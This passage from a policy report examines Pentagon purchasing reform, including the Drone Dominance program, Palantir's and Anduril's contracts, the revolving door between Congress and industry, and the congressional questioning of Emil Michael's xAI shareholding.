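Advocates' best example is Drone Dominance, a Pentagon program for cheap attack drones that grew out of an order Hegseth issued in July 2025. West, the director of DIU, told the Senate that the department would spend $1.1 billion over 18 months, through four open competitions judged by military experts. The department invited 25 companies to the first, at Fort Benning in Georgia, and 23 were startups or new entrants. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Names 25 Vendors for Phase I of ‘Drone Dominance’* (2026) reported that the companies were competing for about $150 million in prototype orders.

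Eleven companies won. The losers can try again because later rounds test different tasks, and new companies may be able to join partway through, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. Military Times' *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon's drone industry* (2026) reported that 49 companies competed in Michigan in June 2026 and 19 advanced to further testing. The process closely resembles what Schimpf described in 2023, with real products, quick orders and frequent new contests.

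The program has also produced equipment. Travis Metz, DIU's deputy director, said in the summer that the department had ordered 30,000 drones, which companies were already delivering, and would order 60,000 more in September. According to UAS Vision's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, the Pentagon hopes larger orders will lower the price from $5,000 to about $3,000 a drone. It wants more than 200,000 drones by 2027.

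The figure of 23 out of 25 overstates the newcomers' success because it counts the companies that the Pentagon invited, most of which did not win. Prime contractors also have little business in $5,000 drones, so the newcomers were mainly competing with one another. The result shows that the Pentagon can create a market for small suppliers, but it is weak evidence that they can take business from Lockheed Martin.

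In May 2026, five newcomers won fixed-price contracts for low-cost munitions. The Senate appropriators' fiscal 2027 bill includes $1.9 billion for munitions from new entrants. But the same bill provides about 21 times as much, $40.6 billion, for long-term contracts to produce nine established munitions, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Lockheed Martin or RTX (formerly Raytheon) makes each of the nine.

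Taiclet's request for more production capacity has therefore attracted far more money than Schimpf's request for new kinds of weapons. Their testimony probably had little effect on the funding. The war with Iran used up American munitions, and the Pentagon can replace them fastest by ordering missiles that already work.

There is little independent evidence on the newer ways of buying. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in February 2025 that DIU lacked the performance goals and measures needed to judge its progress. In June 2025, GAO found that major weapons programs were expected to take almost 12 years to deliver a first usable version. That finding supports the companies' complaint about the old system, but neither it nor a record of orders and delivery dates can show that equipment bought by the new methods works. A drone may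 fly well in front of judges and then fail when a tired soldier uses it in the rain or an enemy jams its radio. Schimpf advised counting how many competitions led to useful solutions, and how quickly. Drone Dominance looks good on speed so far, but its usefulness is harder to judge without public results from ordinary units.

### How a newcomer becomes hard to replace

Some critics think the reforms will replace one group of protected suppliers with another. They worry that a successful newcomer could become a "new incumbent" that the government can no longer easily drop. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, warned of the administration's "fetishization" of Silicon Valley startups and planned to scrutinize its contracting (Kelley, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmaker warns of administration's 'fetishization' of Silicon Valley startups*).

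Suppose a military headquarters buys software to combine its intelligence. Over three years the staff load their data into it, connect it to other systems and train thousands of people. A rival then offers an equally good product, but switching would cost $50 million in new connections and training. The original seller can charge almost $50 million more than its rival and still keep the customer. Without certified cost data, officials may also struggle to judge the price. If the headquarters can order more under a large existing agreement, it has even less reason to hold a new competition.

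Investors add to the pressure. A company that has paid for its own development needs large orders to recover the money, so it has good reason to seek multiyear commitments. These commitments help a supplier survive the valley of death, but they can leave less money for newcomers.

Palantir's Sankar argued that commercial software is built to work with other products, and that officials who put avoiding "vendor lock" above everything else keep useful tools from soldiers. The government can also become trapped by poor software it built itself. That is a fair point, but it does not explain how officials would keep the price down once they depended on Palantir.

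Neither Palantir nor Anduril accounts for a dominant share of Pentagon spending. In 2024 Palantir earned about $1.2 billion from all US government agencies, and Anduril earned around $1 billion from all customers. The Pentagon spent roughly $445 billion on contracts that fiscal year, so even if all that revenue had come from the Pentagon, the two companies' combined share would have been about half of 1 percent. Both have grown quickly since. But a company that receives a tiny share of the budget can still be hard to replace in one kind of software, and Palantir's position in software for commanders is much stronger than its overall share suggests.

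The Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir supports the critics only in part. The Army does not have to spend the full $10 billion over the ten years, and combining contracts can reduce paperwork and win discounts. But if it did spend the full amount, the average of $1 billion a year would nearly equal what Palantir earned from the US government in 2024. The agreement also makes it easier for the Army to buy more from Palantir, while a rival would still need its own contract.

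The critics have better evidence in a one-page memo, "Funding Palantir". On 4 August 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, told officials to provide up to $243.9 million for Palantir's services through March 2027, or about $31 million a month, and to look for ways to fund the work through 2028. *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the memo credits Palantir with helping the department understand delays in producing munitions, but does not specify the products or where the money would come from.

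A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department routinely issues such memos for many companies, but declined to give another example. The work may be worth the price, but an instruction to find money for one named company is hard to reconcile with the "ruthless" competition that Schimpf recommended to CITI. A Pentagon leader chose to give that instruction, so it is also weak evidence against the purchasing laws themselves.

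Both sides can cite TITAN, a truck-mounted Army system that uses AI to recommend targets. Palantir beat RTX in 2024 for a $178.4 million contract to build ten prototypes. In September 2026 the Army ordered eight more systems for $192 million, with $127 million going to Palantir and $65 million to Anduril, according to *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (Lawrence, 2026). As the reformers wanted, a newer company had beaten a prime contractor and reached production in about two and a half years.

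However, the average price rose from about $17.8 million a system to $24 million. The comparison is rough because the two batches contain different mixes of vehicles and equipment, and the contracts may cover different services. It would be more worrying if the price kept rising and no other company could realistically bid for the next batch.

Holding new competitions often, as Schimpf requested in 2023, would be a good defense against this. It works most easily for cheap drones, because a unit can buy from a different company next year without rebuilding its computer systems. For software, a new competition does little good unless the government can move its data and connect a rival's product. The rights to technical data in the fiscal 2027 bills could help, if the final law applies them to commercial suppliers. Anduril had few large programs to defend when Schimpf asked for more competitions,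 and it now has more to lose. In an Army exercise in the summer of 2026, its Lattice software connected the TITAN systems to the rest of the force.

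## Jobs, campaign money and private access

The Army chose Palantir to build the TITAN prototypes in March 2024, while Mike Gallagher still chaired CITI. Three months later he was working for the company. Army officials, not CITI, made the choice, but the timing helps explain why critics treat Gallagher's career as a warning about the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the companies it oversees or pays.

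### Gallagher's move to Palantir

Gallagher became chairman in early 2023, announced in March 2024 that he would resign from the House, and left in April. He started in June at Palantir, which sells software to the military, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir taps former GOP Rep. Mike Gallagher as new defense business head*. The company confirmed the job only in August, but Puck News and other outlets had reported it in March, when he still had about a month left as chairman of the panel that oversees military software.

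House rules let members negotiate for a job while in office. Members who do so must notify the Ethics Committee within three business days and recuse themselves from matters that create a conflict. The notice becomes public only if the member recuses from such a matter, so outsiders often cannot tell when talks began.

A separate federal law bars former House members, for one year after they leave, from contacting anyone in Congress on behalf of someone else to seek official action. Until April 2025, Gallagher could not have phoned a CITI staffer to request a change to the NDAA for Palantir, but he could have told a Palantir lobbyist which staffer to call, what argument would work and when the draft was due. The one-year limit covers only Congress, so he could also have called the Pentagon on his first day, which is a large gap because the Pentagon is Palantir's main customer. Axios' *Palantir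 hires China hawk Mike Gallagher* described his job as finding contract opportunities and guiding research, which the one-year limit does not restrict.

William Hartung, who studies the arms industry at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, called the case "particularly egregious" in Responsible Statecraft's *The last thing we need is a Palantir inspired foreign policy*. He argued that Palantir wants to shape national security policy as a whole, and that Gallagher's hawkish views on China closely matched those of Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. He also acknowledged that the practice is old. In an earlier study, he found that 80 percent of the three- and four-star generals who retired over a five-year period went to work in the arms sector in some way. Buck McKeon, a former chairman of the full committee, founded a lobbying firm that has represented Lockheed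 Martin.

Gallagher described the job as a way to continue the "mission of defending the country". In Nextgov/FCW's *Mike Gallagher talks priorities as Palantir’s new defense business chief*, he said that Palantir's growth would help other new companies survive the valley of death, and that he hoped to "leverage the network that I built for a decade". Hartung took this as a promise to use government connections. However, Gallagher was answering a question about how Palantir would work with startups and investors, and he went on to talk about partnerships with Anduril and the prime contractors. A network built in Congress presumably includes officials too, but this context makes the remark weaker evidence that he planned to use government connections.

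No public evidence links Gallagher's official acts to his later job at Palantir. He was calling for faster adoption of commercial technology at his first hearing, a year before anyone reported the job. Palantir may well have wanted him because of those views, but that is different from having paid for them. Even without a deal, if defense technology firms regularly hire lawmakers who have been friendly to them, a sitting chairman has a reason to be friendly before anyone makes an offer. One career cannot show whether lawmakers act on that incentive. Researchers would need to compare many members to see whether those who later joined the industry had treated it more gently than colleagues with similar politics.

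### What the companies spend

Palantir reported roughly $6 million of federal lobbying in 2024, and Anduril and Scale AI each reported less than half as much. Lockheed Martin reported about $13 million, and RTX more than $10 million. The prime contractors therefore still spend more, but they are also far larger. A rough comparison with sales to the US government gives a different picture:

| Company | Lobbying, 2024 | Sales to the US government, 2024 | Lobbying per $1,000 of sales |
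|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | $6 million | $1.2 billion | $5.00 |
| Lockheed Martin | $13 million | $52 billion | $0.25 |

On this measure, Palantir lobbied about twenty times as hard. Part of the difference is due to size, since a company has to pay for a Washington office before it sells much, and part is due to Palantir's lobbying on matters unrelated to defense. Still, Palantir was able to make its case in Washington. Lobbying reports list the bills and agencies involved, but not which members a lobbyist met or what the lobbyist asked for.

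Companies may not give their own money to candidates, but their political action committees (PACs), which employees fund, may give a candidate $5,000 each for the primary and general elections. A PAC that gave the maximum to all nineteen CITI members would spend $190,000 in a two-year cycle, about 3 percent of what Palantir spent on lobbying in 2024 alone. Employees can also give as individuals, up to $3,300 per election in the 2024 cycle. Ten executives who each gave the same member the maximum for both elections would contribute $66,000, compared with $10,000 from a PAC.

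Comparing only PAC donations would therefore be misleading, especially for Khanna, who refuses PAC money but accepts donations from individuals. A fair total for CITI's members must also include donations from industry employees, and the filings list each donor's employer as the donor described it.

The largest gifts from Palantir's leaders supported candidates who were not on CITI, so they are not evidence about the subcommittee. Responsible Statecraft reported that Peter Thiel gave $15 million to support JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign and that Karp said he gave $360,000 to Joe Biden's reelection effort.

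There is good experimental evidence that donors get better access. In a study published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. The group told some randomly chosen offices that the attendees were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet attendees described as donors.

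The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed votes. Donation records cannot show this either, because companies tend to support members who already agree with them, and those members might have voted the same way without the donation. Votes are also a poor measure of influence on the NDAA. A supplier usually wants a particular definition or exemption, which staff may settle months before members vote on a bill with hundreds of other provisions.

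Donations do not guarantee loyalty either. According to Bloomberg Government's *Silicon Valley’s Congressman Is Taking on AI, Hawking Wealth Tax* (2026), Silicon Valley turned against Khanna in late December 2025, when he was backing a proposed tax on California's billionaires. He had represented the area for almost nine years.

### Staff moves and shareholdings

Apart from Gallagher's, the best-documented moves involve the Senate and the executive branch. Anduril's Christian Brose came from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI from March 2021 to January 2025, according to ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios*, before becoming head of the White House science office. The Intercept (2025) reported that Michael Obadal, an Anduril executive whom Trump nominated as under secretary of the Army, planned to keep $250,000 to $500,000 of Anduril stock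 while in office. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked him to sell it.

Some executives now advise the Pentagon without leaving their companies. In the fall of 2026, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of automated and AI-powered weapons, with roles for Elon Musk and Anduril's Palmer Luckey. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) reported that the recommendations could benefit both men's companies. Such a role is arguably more valuable than testifying to CITI, because Luckey can help define what the military will need before Congress sees a budget request.

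Members and their families can own shares in companies that depend on the Pentagon. The filing by McClain (2026), a Michigan Republican in the House leadership, shows that her husband bought between $100,001 and $250,000 of stock in Musk's xAI on 15 December 2025. Sludge (2026) pointed out that a week later the Pentagon announced plans to put xAI's Grok models on GenAI.mil. The law forbids members and their immediate families to trade on nonpublic information obtained through the member's position. It is fair to ask whether McClain or her husband knew of the agreement, but the timing does not show that they did, and xAI had been a Pentagon contractor since July. The case is more relevant to the rules of the House than to CITI.

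Khanna has disclosed many trades by trusts that hold his family's assets. He has said that he owns no individual stocks himself and that outside managers make the trades. He supports a ban on stock trading by members of Congress.

### Dinners, and a conversation with Musk

On 12 July 2023, six days before CITI's hearing on battlefield AI, Gallagher and Khanna discussed AI with Musk in a live audio event on Twitter. Musk had announced xAI that day. Khanna raised Musk's forecast about artificial general intelligence at the hearing, so informal contact with a company's founder led to a hearing question. Because Khanna named the source, the witnesses and the public could judge the forecast with Musk's interests in mind.

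Private events offer no such check. Gallagher once said he attended the same "innovation dinners" each year. Such dinners leave no transcript, and a lawmaker who hears the same complaint from several guests may not know that they share an investor. Academics and small manufacturers are also less likely to attend.

The usual defense of these contacts, and a strong one, is that legislators need technical knowledge that companies hold. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and an engineer who has watched a drone lose its signal can explain the problem better than most officials. But the engineer's employer has little reason to volunteer failures that a competitor's product would avoid. Members can check what they hear with an independent laboratory or a rival company, which requires little more than time.

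### Khanna questions Emil Michael

In May 2026 Khanna spent just over three minutes asking Michael about his profitable sale of xAI shares, which The Guardian had reported in April. According to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*, Michael disclosed a stake worth $500,000 to $1 million in March 2025 and sold it on 9 January 2026 for $5 million to $25 million. The article's figure of $24 million for his gain is close to the maximum those ranges allow.

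Michael told Khanna that the gain was "about 5X". That is the smallest multiple of the disclosed value that the ranges permit, from $1 million to $5 million. It is plausible, because investors valued xAI at about $50 billion in December 2024 and reportedly at about $230 billion in January 2026, or 4.6 times as much. The largest multiple the ranges permit, fifty times, would be hard to explain.

The order of events matters more than the size of the profit:

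| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Michael takes office as under secretary |
| July 2025 | CDAO gives xAI a contract worth up to $200 million |
| August 2025 | CDAO comes under Michael's authority |
| 18 December 2025 | The Office of Government Ethics issues a certificate for the sale of the xAI shares |
| 22 December 2025 | CDAO and xAI agree to put Grok on GenAI.mil |
| 9 January 2026 | Michael sells the shares |
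| 13 January 2026 | Hegseth announces that Grok will enter classified networks |

Khanna asked about the $200 million contract. Michael replied that he did not need to recuse himself because CDAO was then "a totally different office". The dates support this. He said he recused himself from all xAI matters once CDAO joined his organization "in the fall", and had no input on the company until he had sold his shares. *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025) put the transfer in August. This small discrepancy matters only if he recused himself weeks after the transfer.

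The December agreement is harder to assess, and Khanna did not ask about it. xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) describes it as a partnership with CDAO. By then CDAO reported to Michael, who still owned the shares. His blanket denial would cover this agreement too. If the denial is accurate, another official must have made the decisions.

Two weeks before the agreement, Michael had told reporters that the department would start giving AI tools to its workforce within "days or weeks". He named xAI as one of "four giant companies" behind the growth in AI, Vincent reported. The law bars officials from taking a personal and substantial part in a "particular matter" that affects their own holdings. Choosing which company's model to install would count, but talking about the AI industry in general probably would not, so Michael's remarks do not show that he broke the law. But it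 is difficult to run a department's AI program without taking part in decisions about one of its four main suppliers. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said that no "decent ethics lawyer" would let an official keep AI stock while working on AI. A Pentagon spokesman said Michael had complied with every ethics law and regulation.

Khanna also asked why Michael had not made the recusal public. Michael said that CDAO was not part of the job when he filed his original ethics papers. His explanation is consistent with the agreement published by the U.S. Office of Government Ethics (2025), which does not mention xAI but includes a general promise to avoid matters affecting his holdings. The same agreement required him to sell his shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia within 90 days of confirmation. He kept the xAI stake for nearly eight months after taking office,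 including more than four months in charge of the office that dealt with xAI.

Khanna ended by saying "I'm satisfied," according to Rev's transcript. Bacon thanked Michael for the direct answers, and the next member said he would "take a different route" and asked about innovation hubs. Khanna deserves credit for raising the subject and for getting Michael to make specific denials in public to a subcommittee that it is a crime to mislead. But he accepted the denials without requesting the recusal notice or its date. On this evidence, CITI will ask an official about a conflict of interest once the press has exposed it, but does little to check the answer.

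Senators pressed harder on related matters. In March 2026, Warren questioned Hegseth about reports that the Pentagon gave Grok classified access despite other agencies' security concerns (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026)). In August, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (2026) asked the Pentagon's inspector general to review conflicts of interest in the department's awards. The letter also notes that the fiscal 2027 NDAA proposals include stronger recusal rules and a new code of conduct for staff at the Pentagon's investment offices.

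Fortune (2026) reported that Grok became available to the wider military workforce at the end of August, when GenAI.mil already had 1.7 million users. No official body has publicly found that Michael broke the law. If Khanna becomes chairman in January 2027, he will find it much easier to obtain the recusal notice and the name of the official who approved the December agreement.
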